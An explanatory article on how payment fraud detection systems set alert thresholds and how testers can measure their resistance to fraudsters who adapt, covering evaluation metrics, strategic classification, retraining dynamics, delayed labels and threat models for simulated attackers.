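# Testing fraud detection models against criminals who adapt to stay below the alert threshold

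## How a transaction becomes an alert

Payment fraud detection means finding the few payments, among all those a bank or card processor handles, that a criminal made or tricked somebody into making. Software does nearly all of this work. A card system may see millions of payments a day, and typically well under 1% of them are fraud, according to *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, a chapter of the Fraud Detection Handbook, an open online textbook. The software gives each payment a risk score, a number that rises with the likelihood of fraud. If the score is above a chosen level, called the alert threshold, the bank refuses the payment, asks the customer to confirm it, or passes it to an investigator. Payments below the threshold go through, and usually nobody looks at them again.

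Fraudsters can notice which of their payments succeed and adjust their next attempt. A detection system that works on recorded payments may not work against people who adapt this way, so it needs separate tests against them.

### Following one payment

Suppose somebody uses a card to pay €240 to an online electronics shop at 23:40 on a Saturday. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, set out the controls that such a payment meets, following the system that their industrial partner ran day to day. (The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* gives the same account and draws on theirs, so it isn't independent confirmation.)

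A payment first goes through basic security checks, which take a few milliseconds. They confirm that the card is active, the balance is sufficient, the payment is within the spending limit, and there haven't been too many attempts. For a chip card in a shop, they also check the PIN. Next come the transaction-blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. These rules use only the information in the payment request, with no history, and any payment that matches one is denied immediately. The published example denies any internet payment to an unsecured website. Investigators try to keep these rules very precise because a careless one instantly turns away good customers.

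At this point the system authorises the €240 payment. In this design, the remaining steps run just after authorisation and mainly serve to stop the *next* payment on the same card.

So far the system has worked with raw features, meaning facts about this payment, card and merchant, such as the amount, the time or the merchant's country. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from aggregated features, which the system computes from earlier activity on the same card or at the same merchant terminal. The Fraud Detection Handbook calls it close to impossible to tell fraud from honest payments on raw information alone. Buying electronics for €240 late on a Saturday is ordinary, but less so on a card that normally buys groceries and has already made four payments in the last hour. A worked example in the Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* has fifteen inputs, and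 only three describe the payment by itself (its amount, whether it fell on a weekend, and whether it fell at night). The other twelve are the customer's number of payments and average amount, and the terminal's number of payments and level of fraud risk, each over one, seven and thirty days.

Scoring rules and the model then use the full list of features. Like blocking rules, scoring rules are written by hand, but they can use history, and they produce a score instead of refusing the payment. The published example gives a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another one on a different continent. Such rules catch only tricks that an investigator has already seen. The model learns from past payments with known outcomes, and it can combine many features at once in ways that no investigator would have thought of. Investigators can't edit the model, so changing it requires retraining.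 Its developers estimate how well it will do with a held-out test, which measures it on recorded payments that they kept out of the training.

Other systems put the parts in a different order. In *ARMS* (2020), a method for managing fraud rules, the model runs first. Each rule can then use the score, the amount, or both to accept, alert or decline, and a priority list determines the action when rules conflict. The online-banking system in *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework for Real-Time Online Banking Transaction Fraud* (2026) scores every payment before executing it. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) explains that fraud control on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment network, also has to come before the payment is executed, because the paying bank cannot reverse a transfer once it has settled.

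In a test, the order in which the rules and the model run probably matters less than their joint control over the decision. Lunghi and colleagues treat a payment as accepted only when both the rules and the model accept it. A fraud that scores below the threshold may still break a rule about amounts, so testing an attack against the model alone can overstate what a fraudster would get through the whole system.

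### From score to decision

In the simplest version there is one threshold $t$, and the system flags any payment whose score is above $t$. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, argues that financial institutions rarely work like this, and writes the decision with two thresholds, a lower one $\lambda_L$ and a higher one $\lambda_H$. For a payment with score $S$:

- approve if $S \le \lambda_L$;
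- send to an analyst for review if $\lambda_L < S < \lambda_H$;
- block if $S \ge \lambda_H$.

Many systems also have a challenge, in which the customer must confirm the payment or pass an extra check. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail-banking process in which the alert goes to the customer first, and fraud specialists take over if the customer doesn't respond. Some card systems skip the investigators and text the cardholder about the highest-scoring transactions, though the Fraud Detection Handbook warns that this can damage the customer's trust.

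A flagged transaction can still go through if no analyst reviews it in time. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, and the transfer settles by default if no analyst has dealt with it by then. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated this queue. Under one fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired, and scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match when alerts arrive cut that to 2%. Many of the simulator's settings are assumptions, so 52% is not an estimate for any real bank. But because alerts can expire, a tester should count the frauds that the system flagged separately from the frauds that analysts stopped.

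### Why there is a threshold at all

Flagging every payment would catch every fraud, but it would require far too many investigators. They check each alert by reviewing the card's recent payments and telephoning the cardholder, which is slow. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues agreed with their industrial partner to assume that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The Fraud Detection Handbook estimates that real teams can check closer to 0.1% of payments than 1%. Investigators who see too many false alarms may also start to ignore alerts.

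Declines also affect customers. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that people who have more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. Javelin, a consultancy, estimates that 15% of cardholders had at least one payment wrongly declined in a year, and reports that 39% of declined cardholders abandoned the card. These figures don't deserve much weight, because Visa is promoting its own risk technology and Javelin's estimate is undated, but it would be surprising if declines made people use a card more.

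A missed fraud has its own costs: the amount itself, whatever else the thief takes from the same card, and some damage to the bank's name. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* expresses the trade-off as an average loss per payment,

$$\frac{FN \cdot c_{FN} + FP \cdot c_{FP}}{N},$$

where $FN$ is the number of missed frauds, $FP$ the number of legitimate payments flagged, $N$ the number of all payments, and the two $c$'s are the costs of one mistake of each kind. Choosing the threshold means choosing how many of one mistake to accept for fewer of the other. Unfortunately nobody agrees on how to set the costs. For a wrongly blocked Pix transfer Zeimarani and colleagues use R\$50 plus 2% of the amount, and they list this openly as an assumption.

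### Where the labels come from

Training and testing both require knowing which payments were fraud. Investigators label some payments "genuine" or "fraudulent" after speaking to the cardholder. Other labels come from cardholders who spot a strange payment on a statement and dispute it, which can lead to a chargeback, the forced return of the money. The system records the remaining payments as genuine once enough time, such as a month, passes without a dispute. A fraud that the system missed and the customer never noticed therefore enters the training data as genuine.

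So labels come late, and the quick ones are mainly for payments the system had already flagged. Analysts can partly remedy this by reviewing some payments at random, which *FAA Framework* (2025) describes as crucial for finding new kinds of fraud that existing models might miss.

### Recall, precision, false-positive rate and AUC

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 payments, 1,000 (0.1%) are fraud. For comparison, fraud made up 0.19% and 0.24% of the two sets of European online card payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, and 0.0056% of Pix transfers end in an accepted fraud claim.

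We assume that the scores of legitimate payments follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and that fraud scores follow N(2.5,1). Normal curves make the arithmetic easy to check. Real scores won't follow these curves, and many run from 0 to 1, but the measures below depend only on how the payments rank.

With the threshold at 2.326, 1.00% of N(0,1) lies above it, so the system flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate payments. The threshold is 0.174 below the average fraud score, and about 56.9% of frauds score above it. The system catches 569 frauds and misses 431.

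- Recall is the share of all frauds that the system flags: 569 / 1,000 = 56.9%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that it flags: 9,990 / 999,000 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraud: 569 / (569 + 9,990) = 5.4%.

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds excellent and a precision of 5.4% sounds dreadful, and they describe the same system. There are 999 legitimate payments for every fraud, so a small fraction of them is enough to swamp the frauds. (Plain accuracy is worse than useless here. This system is right about 98.96% of payments, and one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%.)

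AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. A model that guessed at random would get 0.5. In the example, the difference between a fraud score and a legitimate score is normal with mean 2.5 and variance 2, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.961,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of N(0,1) that lies below a point. No threshold appears in this formula. Moving the threshold leaves the AUC at 0.961 and changes everything that the bank and its customers would notice:

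| Threshold | False-positive rate | False alerts | Frauds caught, of 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 49,950 | 804 | 1.6% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 9,990 | 569 | 5.4% |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 999 | 278 | 22% |
| 4.000 | 0.003% | 32 | 67 | 68% |

If the million payments are one day's traffic and investigators can check about 100 of them, they can handle only the number of alerts in the bottom row, which means catching 67 frauds in 1,000. To catch 569 instead, a bank has to use automatic blocks or customer challenges for most of the alerts.

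At the threshold score of 2.326, the fraud curve is about 14.7 times as high as the legitimate curve, but legitimate payments are 999 times as common, so there are about 68 legitimate payments for each fraud. Lowering the threshold a little would therefore add about 68 false alerts for each extra fraud caught. By the average-loss formula above, 2.326 is the right threshold if a missed fraud costs about 68 times as much as a false alert. If it costs more than that, the threshold should be lower.

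AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no bank could use in practice, so it can rank the worse of two models higher. On simulated payments, the Fraud Detection Handbook compared a decision tree of unlimited depth with a tree of depth two. The deeper tree had the higher AUC, at 0.788 against 0.763, but its average precision, which summarises precision across the levels of recall, was lower, at 0.309 against 0.496.

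### Private thresholds and published ones

The bank chooses the 2.326 in the example, can change it at any time, and has no reason to tell anyone what it is. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could not disclose any of their partner's real rules, so they printed made-up but realistic ones instead.

Legal thresholds are different because they are public. A resolution of Brazil's central bank limits Pix transfers by private individuals to R\$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., though customers can opt for a higher limit. The account takeovers that Zeimarani and colleagues simulate stay within this limit. The amounts at which a bank must report a transaction to the authorities are also public, so criminals can practice structuring (splitting a sum so that no piece reaches the reporting threshold) without having to find the threshold by experiment.

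A fraudster who wants to stay under a private threshold first has to learn roughly where it is. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes the brute-force method, in which a fraudster spends on many compromised cards, loses some to blocks, and learns from the rest what the model accepts as genuine. Testers still have to measure how many of the 569 frauds the system would catch once fraudsters adapt, whether they prepare in advance or learn from approvals and declines as they go. Testers also have to search for fraud just under the threshold and attack the system again after each change.

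## Why a good held-out score does not show resistance to adaptation

The 56.9% recall in the example is the kind of figure that a held-out test produces. It comes from frauds that people committed before the model was there to stop them. Banks usually check a new model in several other ways too:

- AUC, as defined earlier.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap, over all possible thresholds, between recall and the false-positive rate. In the example it is 0.789, at a threshold of 1.25.
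- Calibration compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. Of the payments to which a model gives a 2% chance of fraud, about 2% should turn out to be fraud.
- Out-of-time testing uses payments from a later period than the training data, such as July payments for a model that learned from January to June.
- The population stability index (PSI) compares today's scores with the scores at the time of development. An analyst sorts payments into bins by score, often ten, and computes

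$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of payments in bin $i$ at development and $q_i$ is the share now. Zero means that nothing has changed, and many analysts ignore anything below 0.1.

These checks find faults, and a model that fails them is unlikely to work against live criminals. But they all rely on future fraud looking much like past fraud. This is true even of out-of-time testing, which uses payments from after the training period. The people who made the July payments faced whatever model the bank ran in July, and they couldn't respond to one it hadn't switched on yet. PSI does use live payments, but it pools all of them, and in the example only one payment in a thousand is fraud, so a change in the fraudulent payments would barely affect it.

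### What US supervisors ask of a model

For fifteen years, the standard reference for American banks was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on model risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both that letter and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance. Two other regulators issued the same text, and *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the OCC's earlier guidance.

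The new guidance describes roughly the checks above in general terms. Developers may test a model on data from outside the training sample and from later periods, and compare it with alternatives. Validators compare its outputs with what happened. After launch, the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected, given changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions. None of the passages on testing, validation and monitoring deals with people, such as criminals, who change their behaviour because of the model.

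A bank could still include an adversarial test in "effective challenge", the guidance's term for critical review by independent experts who have the standing to force changes, but that would be the bank's own decision. The Federal Reserve sets no enforceable standard here, and it expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes deterministic rules, including the handwritten blocking rules used alongside a fraud model to make decisions. A fraud model can therefore satisfy the guidance without anyone having tried to get a fraud past it.

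### When it pays to adapt

Whether a fraudster adapts depends on how much money and effort it takes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the office counted them could buy more without reading them.

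In their model one player publishes a classifier $f$, which gives $+1$ for "accept" and $-1$ for "reject". The other player sees $f$ and may change their features from $x$ to $y$, at a cost $c(x,y)$. The best response is

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; f(y) - c(x,y).$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. Anyone the classifier already accepts therefore stays put, and anyone it rejects moves to the lowest-cost acceptable $y$ if that cost is less than 2.

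For payments, let $g$ be what the fraudster gains if a payment goes through, with nothing gained if the bank flags it. Suppose also that lowering the score costs $k$ per point. A fraud with score $S$ above the threshold $t$ costs $k(S-t)$ to bring down to the threshold, so the fraudster adapts only if

$$k(S - t) < g, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad S < t + \frac{g}{k}.$$

The fraudster stops just under $t$ because lowering the score further would cost more and gain nothing. The ratio $g/k$ is the fraudster's reach, measured in score points. If the purchase is worth $g$ = €240 and lowering the score by one point costs $k$ = €240 in smaller baskets, better accounts and lost time, the reach is 1 point.

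A fraudster who doesn't know the alert threshold $t$ exactly will leave a margin below it. It makes sense to keep lowering the score until the extra chance of approval no longer justifies the next change. Adapted frauds should then collect in a band below $t$.

*Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, a 2026 paper by Tan, Zhao and colleagues, written with staff of the payments company Ant Group, sets up the fraudster's problem in almost the same way. The fraudster looks for the cheapest change that leaves the transaction fraudulent and makes the model accept it. The paper puts the black-market price of an account about six months old at around $42 and that of a new one at around $21, so a better value for the feature "account age" costs another $21 or so. According to statistics from the researchers' partner company, over 60% of fraudsters gave up buying new accounts for this purpose when the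 price rose, as the inequality predicts, though the paper doesn't explain how the company counted.

Hardt and colleagues describe an older line of work, which includes the model Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004, as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. They thought this a poor fit for their problem because a good student and a good college both gain from an admission. The zero-sum assumption fits a bank and a thief better, but it doesn't fit a bank and its honest customers, who want their payments approved as much as the bank does.

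### The example after fraudsters adapt

If the fraudsters in the running example have a reach of 1, those with scores between 2.326 and 3.326 lower them below the threshold. We assume the new scores are spread evenly over the 0.1 just below it. Of the 569 frauds that the system used to catch, 365 now get through, and the other 204 have scores too high to bring below the threshold.

| Measure | Before | After |
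|---|---|---|
| Recall | 56.9% | 20.4% |
| Precision | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Alerts | 10,559 | 10,194 |
| AUC | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| KS statistic | 0.789 | 0.789 |
| Frauds in the top-scoring tenth of payments | 888 | 888 |
| PSI against "before", ten equal bins | | 0 |

The "after" column favors the bank, since it uses fresh data and assumes the bank knows which payments were fraud. Even so, someone who looked only at the lower half of the table would conclude that nothing had changed.

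AUC barely changes because it is an average of ranks. It equals the share of legitimate payments that score below each fraud, averaged over all frauds. A fraud that scores 3.0 outranks 99.87% of legitimate payments. After its score drops to 2.3, it still outranks 98.93% of them. The bank now approves the payment instead of flagging it, but the fraud's contribution to the average has fallen by less than one percentage point. For the 365 frauds that move, the average fall is about 0.8 of a percentage point. These are 36.5% of all frauds, so AUC falls by 0.365 × 0.008, or about 0.003.

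The alert threshold limits how far AUC can fall when caught frauds move into the band just below it. Only 1% of legitimate payments score above the threshold of 2.326, and only 1.3% score above the bottom of the band, so a fraud in the band still outscores at least 98.7% of legitimate payments. If all 569 caught frauds moved there, recall would be zero but AUC would still be about 0.956. With a stricter threshold, AUC would fall even less, because fewer legitimate payments score above it.

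The KS statistic doesn't move at all. Its largest gap is at 1.25, and every adapted fraud still scores far above that. With ten equal bins, the adapted frauds also stay in the top bin, so the PSI is zero and that bin contains exactly as many frauds as a well-calibrated model would predict. Narrow bins would help here. In the band from 2.226 to 2.326, a model calibrated on the old data predicts that 1.3% of payments are fraud, and the true figure is now about 12%. (Searching that band is the subject of a later section.)

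Recall at the threshold in use does show the problem, but it depends heavily on the reach. Recall falls to 37% with a reach of 0.5 and to 3.4% with a reach of 2. Held-out tests contain no information about the reach, so a tester has to estimate it another way.

### If the bank plans for it

Hardt and colleagues let the classifier's designer move first and anticipate the response. Suppose the bank knows that the reach is 1 and lowers the threshold by 1, to 1.326. Fraudsters can now bring scores of up to 2.326 under the new threshold, so the bank catches the frauds that start above 2.326, the original 569.

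In the theory, honest people adapt too. Those with scores between 1.326 and 2.326 would also lower them below the new threshold, so every decision would be the same as before anyone adapted. But honest cardholders don't know their scores, and most don't know they should try to lower them. If they don't adapt, the bank flags 9.2% of legitimate payments, which is about 92,300 false alerts instead of 9,990. The theory's result is therefore much less reassuring for fraud detection than for college admissions.

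The good mathematical results also need costs with a special structure, which Hardt and colleagues call separable:

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}.$$

Under separable costs, roughly, each state has a value, and moving to a higher-valued state costs the difference. The best classifier is then a threshold, and a classifier close to the best can be learned efficiently. With costs in general, even learning a classifier close to the best can be computationally intractable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because they make moving between any two states free in at least one direction. The running example has this property, since raising the score is free. Real changes need not have it, since switching between two kinds of merchant may cost a thief something in either direction.

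The approach can still work with some error in the assumed costs. On review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the classifier from Hardt and colleagues beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumed costs were inaccurate. But a bank may not know the costs even roughly. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) deals with a situation much closer to a bank's, in which the learner knows neither people's costs nor their original features and sees only the features they choose to present.

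Keeping the threshold secret makes adapting harder but doesn't prevent it. Fraudsters can probe for the threshold, and Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier can also leak.

### Retraining on what the fraudsters did last time

A bank might reply that it retrains its model often, so any adaptation will soon be in the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the notation to examine this. Let $\theta$ be the settings of a model, $\ell(Z;\theta)$ the loss when that model handles a payment $Z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of payments that people make while the model is in use. The bank wants to know the new model's *performative risk*,

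$$\text{PR}(\theta_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{new}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta_{\text{new}}).$$

A held-out test estimates something else:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta_{\text{new}}).$$

The model is the same in both formulas, but the payments come from people responding to different models. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the number the bank wants.

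Retraining means choosing the $\theta$ that does best on the latest data, releasing it, collecting new data and choosing again. If this process settles, the resulting model is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is already the best choice for the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a definite curve everywhere) and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in people's behaviour. If any of these three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. With slightly different conditions on the loss, the stable model is also close to the best one available.

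The running example does not meet these conditions, because a payment's cost to the bank jumps when its score crosses the threshold. All costs here are measured in false alerts, and a missed fraud costs as much as 68 of them, as before. Each month the bank picks the threshold that would have cost it least on last month's payments, and then fraudsters with a reach of 1 respond.

| Month | Threshold | Cost predicted from last month's data | Cost after fraudsters respond |
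|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.326 | 39,300 | 64,100 |
| 2 | 2.226 | 39,700 | 65,100 |
| 3 | 2.126 | 40,800 | 66,700 |
| 4 | 2.026 | 43,000 | 69,000 |
| 5 | 1.926 | 46,300 | 72,200 |
| 6 | 2.926 | 46,900 | 64,500 |
| 7 | 2.326 | 39,300 | 64,100 |

At the end of month 1, many frauds score just below the threshold of 2.326. Lowering it by 0.1 would have caught all of them for about 3,000 more false alerts, which appears worthwhile. But the fraudsters then lower their scores too, and the cycle repeats. By month 5 there are so many false alerts that the option that appears to cost the bank least is to raise the threshold to 2.926, which misses the adapted frauds and catches only those whose scores the fraudsters could not lower enough to avoid an alert. Fraudsters then no longer need to lower their scores so far, ordinary-looking fraud reappears between 2.326 and 2.826, and the bank returns to its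 original threshold.

Every month's prediction is too low by at least 17,000. Flagging nothing at all would cost 68,000, so in months 4 and 5 the bank would save money by switching the system off. The best fixed threshold against these fraudsters is about 2.54, at a cost of 63,400, and this procedure never finds it. (Real retraining changes the score as well as the threshold, and could do better than this. A bank that got its labels late would do worse.)

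Perdomo and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ doesn't change over time, so the same model always encounters the same behaviour. But fraudsters need time to find out what a new model accepts. Live results may therefore agree with the held-out test for the first days or weeks after release, and that agreement is weak evidence of how the model will perform later.

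The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) distinguishes the two theories by their assumptions. Performative prediction assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to the model, while strategic classification starts from what people want and what they give up by changing their behaviour. A tester can take the attacker model from strategic classification and the quantity to estimate from performative prediction.

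### Late labels and missing ones

The example so far assumes that the bank knows immediately which payments are fraud. Suppose instead that it confirms flagged frauds within a few days but learns about the rest only when customers dispute them. Just after the fraudsters adapt, before any disputes arrive, the bank sees 204 confirmed frauds per million payments, down from 569. To the bank, this looks like a 64% fall in fraud. Precision also drops from 5.4% to 2.0%, but that is as consistent with less fraud as with adaptation, so the bank has no evidence of its mistake until the disputes arrive.

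The delay in reviewing payments hinders fraudsters too. Lunghi and colleagues note that an approved payment doesn't prove that a trick has worked, because an investigator may review the payment later and block the card.

Many labels never arrive. In *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy*, Dhama (2026) explains that a fraudulent payment is labelled only if the bank approves it, somebody reports it, and the report arrives before the data set closes. In an example with a stolen card, Dhama assumes probabilities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85 for these steps, without measuring them. They multiply to 0.38, so most of the fraud would go unlabelled even though each step is fairly likely.

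The approval step creates what statisticians call selective labels, because the system's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, show the scale of this at eBay. Their training set had about 2.06 million approved transactions with labels and 3.91 million blocked ones without. (These are counts from one training set, so they don't give the share of eBay's traffic that it blocks.)

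When a bank replaces one model with another, labels from approved payments can show how the new model handles frauds that the old one missed, but not how it handles the kinds of payment that the old one always stopped. If the new model is more likely to approve some of those, fraudsters can exploit this, and the held-out data contain no outcomes that would reveal it.

Results can also change sharply from month to month for reasons that a single test period would not reveal. Qu and colleagues tested on payments from April to July 2026, using chargebacks recorded as of 1 September. At a threshold that caught 80% of fraud by value, the existing production model had a precision of 61.27% in April and 19.27% in May. They attribute the difference to a changing mix of fraud. The paper does not show that fraudsters were adapting to the model, but a validator who tested only on April's payments would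 have expected about three times the precision that the bank got in May.

The mix matters partly because different frauds produce labels in different ways. Dhama sorts them into five classes:

| Kind of fraud | Where the label comes from, or why it fails |
|---|---|
| Stolen card or account takeover | The victim notices and disputes the payment |
| False dispute | The cardholder lies about a genuine purchase, so a legitimate payment gets a fraud label |
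| Bust-out, in which a false identity builds up credit and then spends it all at once | No label exists during the build-up, and one arrives only when the lender writes off the debt |
| Merchant fraud, such as payments through a phantom shop | The merchant's own bank has to detect it |
| Scam in which the victim sends the money | The victim authorises the payment, and it may look like any other |

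A single recall figure averages over whichever kinds of fraud got labels. If most of the labeled cases are stolen cards, a recall of 57% is very little evidence of how well the model catches scams or bust-outs. A fraudster could also adapt by switching from a kind of fraud that victims report to one they don't, and the measured recall might even improve.

Dhama also proves that if scam payments and ordinary payments have the same distribution of features, no model can detect scams with an AUC above 0.5 using transaction data alone. This follows almost directly from the assumption, and only data from a given bank can show how nearly the assumption holds there. Dhama's classification of fraud is more useful to a tester than the proof, because it suggests reporting results separately for each kind.

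### The attack of January 2023

Tan and colleagues report on a live system that seems to have had this problem. It belongs to their partner, which they describe only as the world's leading online payment enterprise. Attacks on the company's fraud detection system abruptly worsened from 1 January 2023, and its loss rate doubled that month. The company's risk-control analysts concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the system and were falsifying their transactions to exploit them. The paper doesn't identify the flaws or the data the system was trained on.

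The researchers then trained models on the company's transactions from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on those from 28 November to 28 January, using user complaints as the labels. They were mainly interested in a defence, which a later section covers, but they also tracked a conventional model's daily F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. There were few falsified transactions in the first 34 days. After 1 January, the model's F1 dropped sharply.

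The fall in F1 suggests that the fraud itself had changed. More fraudsters in January might have doubled the losses, but more fraud of the old kind should raise precision and leave recall unchanged, so F1 would have gone up. The fall doesn't prove that the fraudsters were responding to the detector, since an unrelated new scheme could have had the same effect. The only evidence that they were is the word of the company's own analysts, which the researchers had no incentive to question because they had a defence to demonstrate.

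Thirty-four days is a respectable length for an out-of-time test. If the researchers' data had ended on 31 December, they would have found no sign in the conventional model's results of what happened the next day.

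## Specifying the attacker and the measures of success

Recorded payments contain no frauds by someone who has studied the new model, so the tester has to simulate such an attacker, and the result depends heavily on what that attacker can do. Lunghi and colleagues tried several simple attacks on the same detector, all prepared in advance. When the attacker could set every feature, the best attack got 86% of frauds through. When the attacker could set only the features of the payment itself, not the aggregated ones, the best attack got 26% through. Either figure is of little use for judging the detector unless the assumptions about the attacker are reported with it.

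A threat model is a written statement of those assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, can change and must pay. It's worth finishing before anyone runs an attack, because afterwards it is tempting to choose an attacker that makes the system look good, or one that makes it look bad if the tester is selling a defence.

The attacker's aim here is evasion, which means getting frauds past the existing model. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues separate this from poisoning, where attackers plant payments in the training data to distort the next model, and from attacks that cause so many false alarms that the system becomes unusable. They think poisoning a large payment system is very hard, because even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough payments to matter. It may be easier where a bank retrains mostly on recent data. A tester who leaves out poisoning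 and false-alarm attacks should record that too.

### Dividing up the features

In the FRAUD-RLA paper, Lunghi and colleagues write a transaction as three lists of features:

$$x = \langle x_c, x_k, x_u \rangle.$$

The attacker sets the controllable features $x_c$, can see but not change the known features $x_k$, and can neither see nor change the unknown features $x_u$. The detector $f$ returns 1 if it blocks the payment and 0 if it accepts it. In each round the attacker looks at $x_k$, chooses $x_c$, submits the payment and learns $f(x)$. Both $x_k$ and $x_u$ generally differ from one payment to the next. The attack ends after $t_{\max}$ rounds because anyone can attempt only a limited number of frauds.

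Suppose a thief has bought a card number online and wants to make the €240 electronics purchase from earlier. The detector uses the fifteen inputs from the Fraud Detection Handbook's example, plus the card's brand and issuing country.

| Inputs | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amount; night or day; weekend or weekday (3) | Controllable | The thief chooses what to buy and when |
| Card brand; issuing country (2) | Known | The card number reveals them |
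| Cardholder's number of payments and average amount over 1, 7 and 30 days (6) | Unknown | A stolen number doesn't come with a bank statement |
| Shop terminal's number of payments and fraud risk over 1, 7 and 30 days (6) | Unknown | The thief can't see the shop's other payments |

Some evidence suggests that thieves are this ignorant. Lunghi (2025), in a doctoral thesis, modelled fraudsters' actions using real industrial data and concluded that they have limited knowledge of the cards they steal. Most also seem to make their first fraudulent transaction on a card without considering how its owner had used it. But these thieves may never have needed the owner's history, and some might look for it if the detector improved.

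A thief can still influence a feature without knowing its value. Suppose the cardholder made six payments averaging €25 in the past week, and the system includes the current payment when it computes its features. One €240 purchase raises the weekly average to about €56 and the count to 7. Four €60 purchases raise the average only to €39, but the count reaches 10. The thief knows what each purchase adds but not what the cardholder has already spent, so it's hard for the thief to tell which plan would get the lower score. A test has to recompute the aggregated features after every payment, because overwriting them directly would let the simulated thief do things that no real thief could.

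What an attacker knows and can change depends on the type of attacker as well as the detector. Earlier attacks on a banking system called BankSealer assumed that the thief had put malware on the victim's device and could watch the card's past transactions. Such a thief knows the cardholder's history, but not the terminal's history without also controlling the terminal. A dishonest merchant controls a terminal and can change how many payments it receives, so a bank that worries about both kinds of criminal needs two threat models.

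The value of knowing the history follows from a simple inequality. Taking averages over all the cards that look the same to the thief,

$$\max_{x_c}\, \mathbb{E}\big[1 - f(x_c, x_k, x_u)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_c}\,\big(1 - f(x_c, x_k, x_u)\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the best evasion rate for a thief who must treat all these cards alike, and the right side is the best rate for a thief who sees each card's history and can adjust to it. For example, suppose half the cardholders shop only by day and half only by night, and the detector blocks any payment at an hour unusual for that cardholder. The first thief gets 50% of payments through at any hour, while the second gets 100% through.

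### Knowledge, feedback, cards and costs

Researchers often label attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows it completely, a black-box attacker has no prior knowledge of it, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. These labels are too vague for a test. For example, Lunghi and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Carminati and colleagues in which even the "black-box" attacker knows the card's previous transactions and has a data set similar to the bank's. It's clearer to list separately whether the attacker knows the type of model, its features, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the alert threshold.

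The attacker specification should list access to data separately. An attacker who wants to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the bank's detector, generally needs payments labelled as fraud or genuine. A mimicry attack copies legitimate behaviour, so the attacker needs only genuine payments, which are easier to get because they make up most of almost any sample.

A thief normally learns whether a payment went through but not what score it received. A block may still follow an approval, and a decline may only mean that the card has no money left. If the system can also challenge customers, a challenge suggests that the score was suspicious but not high enough for a block. The tester has to decide which of these signals the attacker gets and how long each takes to arrive.

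Lunghi and colleagues ask how many cards an attacker needs to pose a realistic threat, but they leave the question open. With an unlimited supply, a thief could use each card once while studying the model, never worry about delayed blocks, and finish before the bank retrained it. Stolen cards are plentiful. According to Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025*, card-testing services on Telegram helped to validate at least 27 million card records that year. But this is a vendor's count for the whole criminal market, and it doesn't show how many of one bank's cards a single group might hold. With so little evidence, I would distrust any test that used only one number of cards. Running the same attack with 50, 500 and 5,000 cards shows how much the result depends on the supply.

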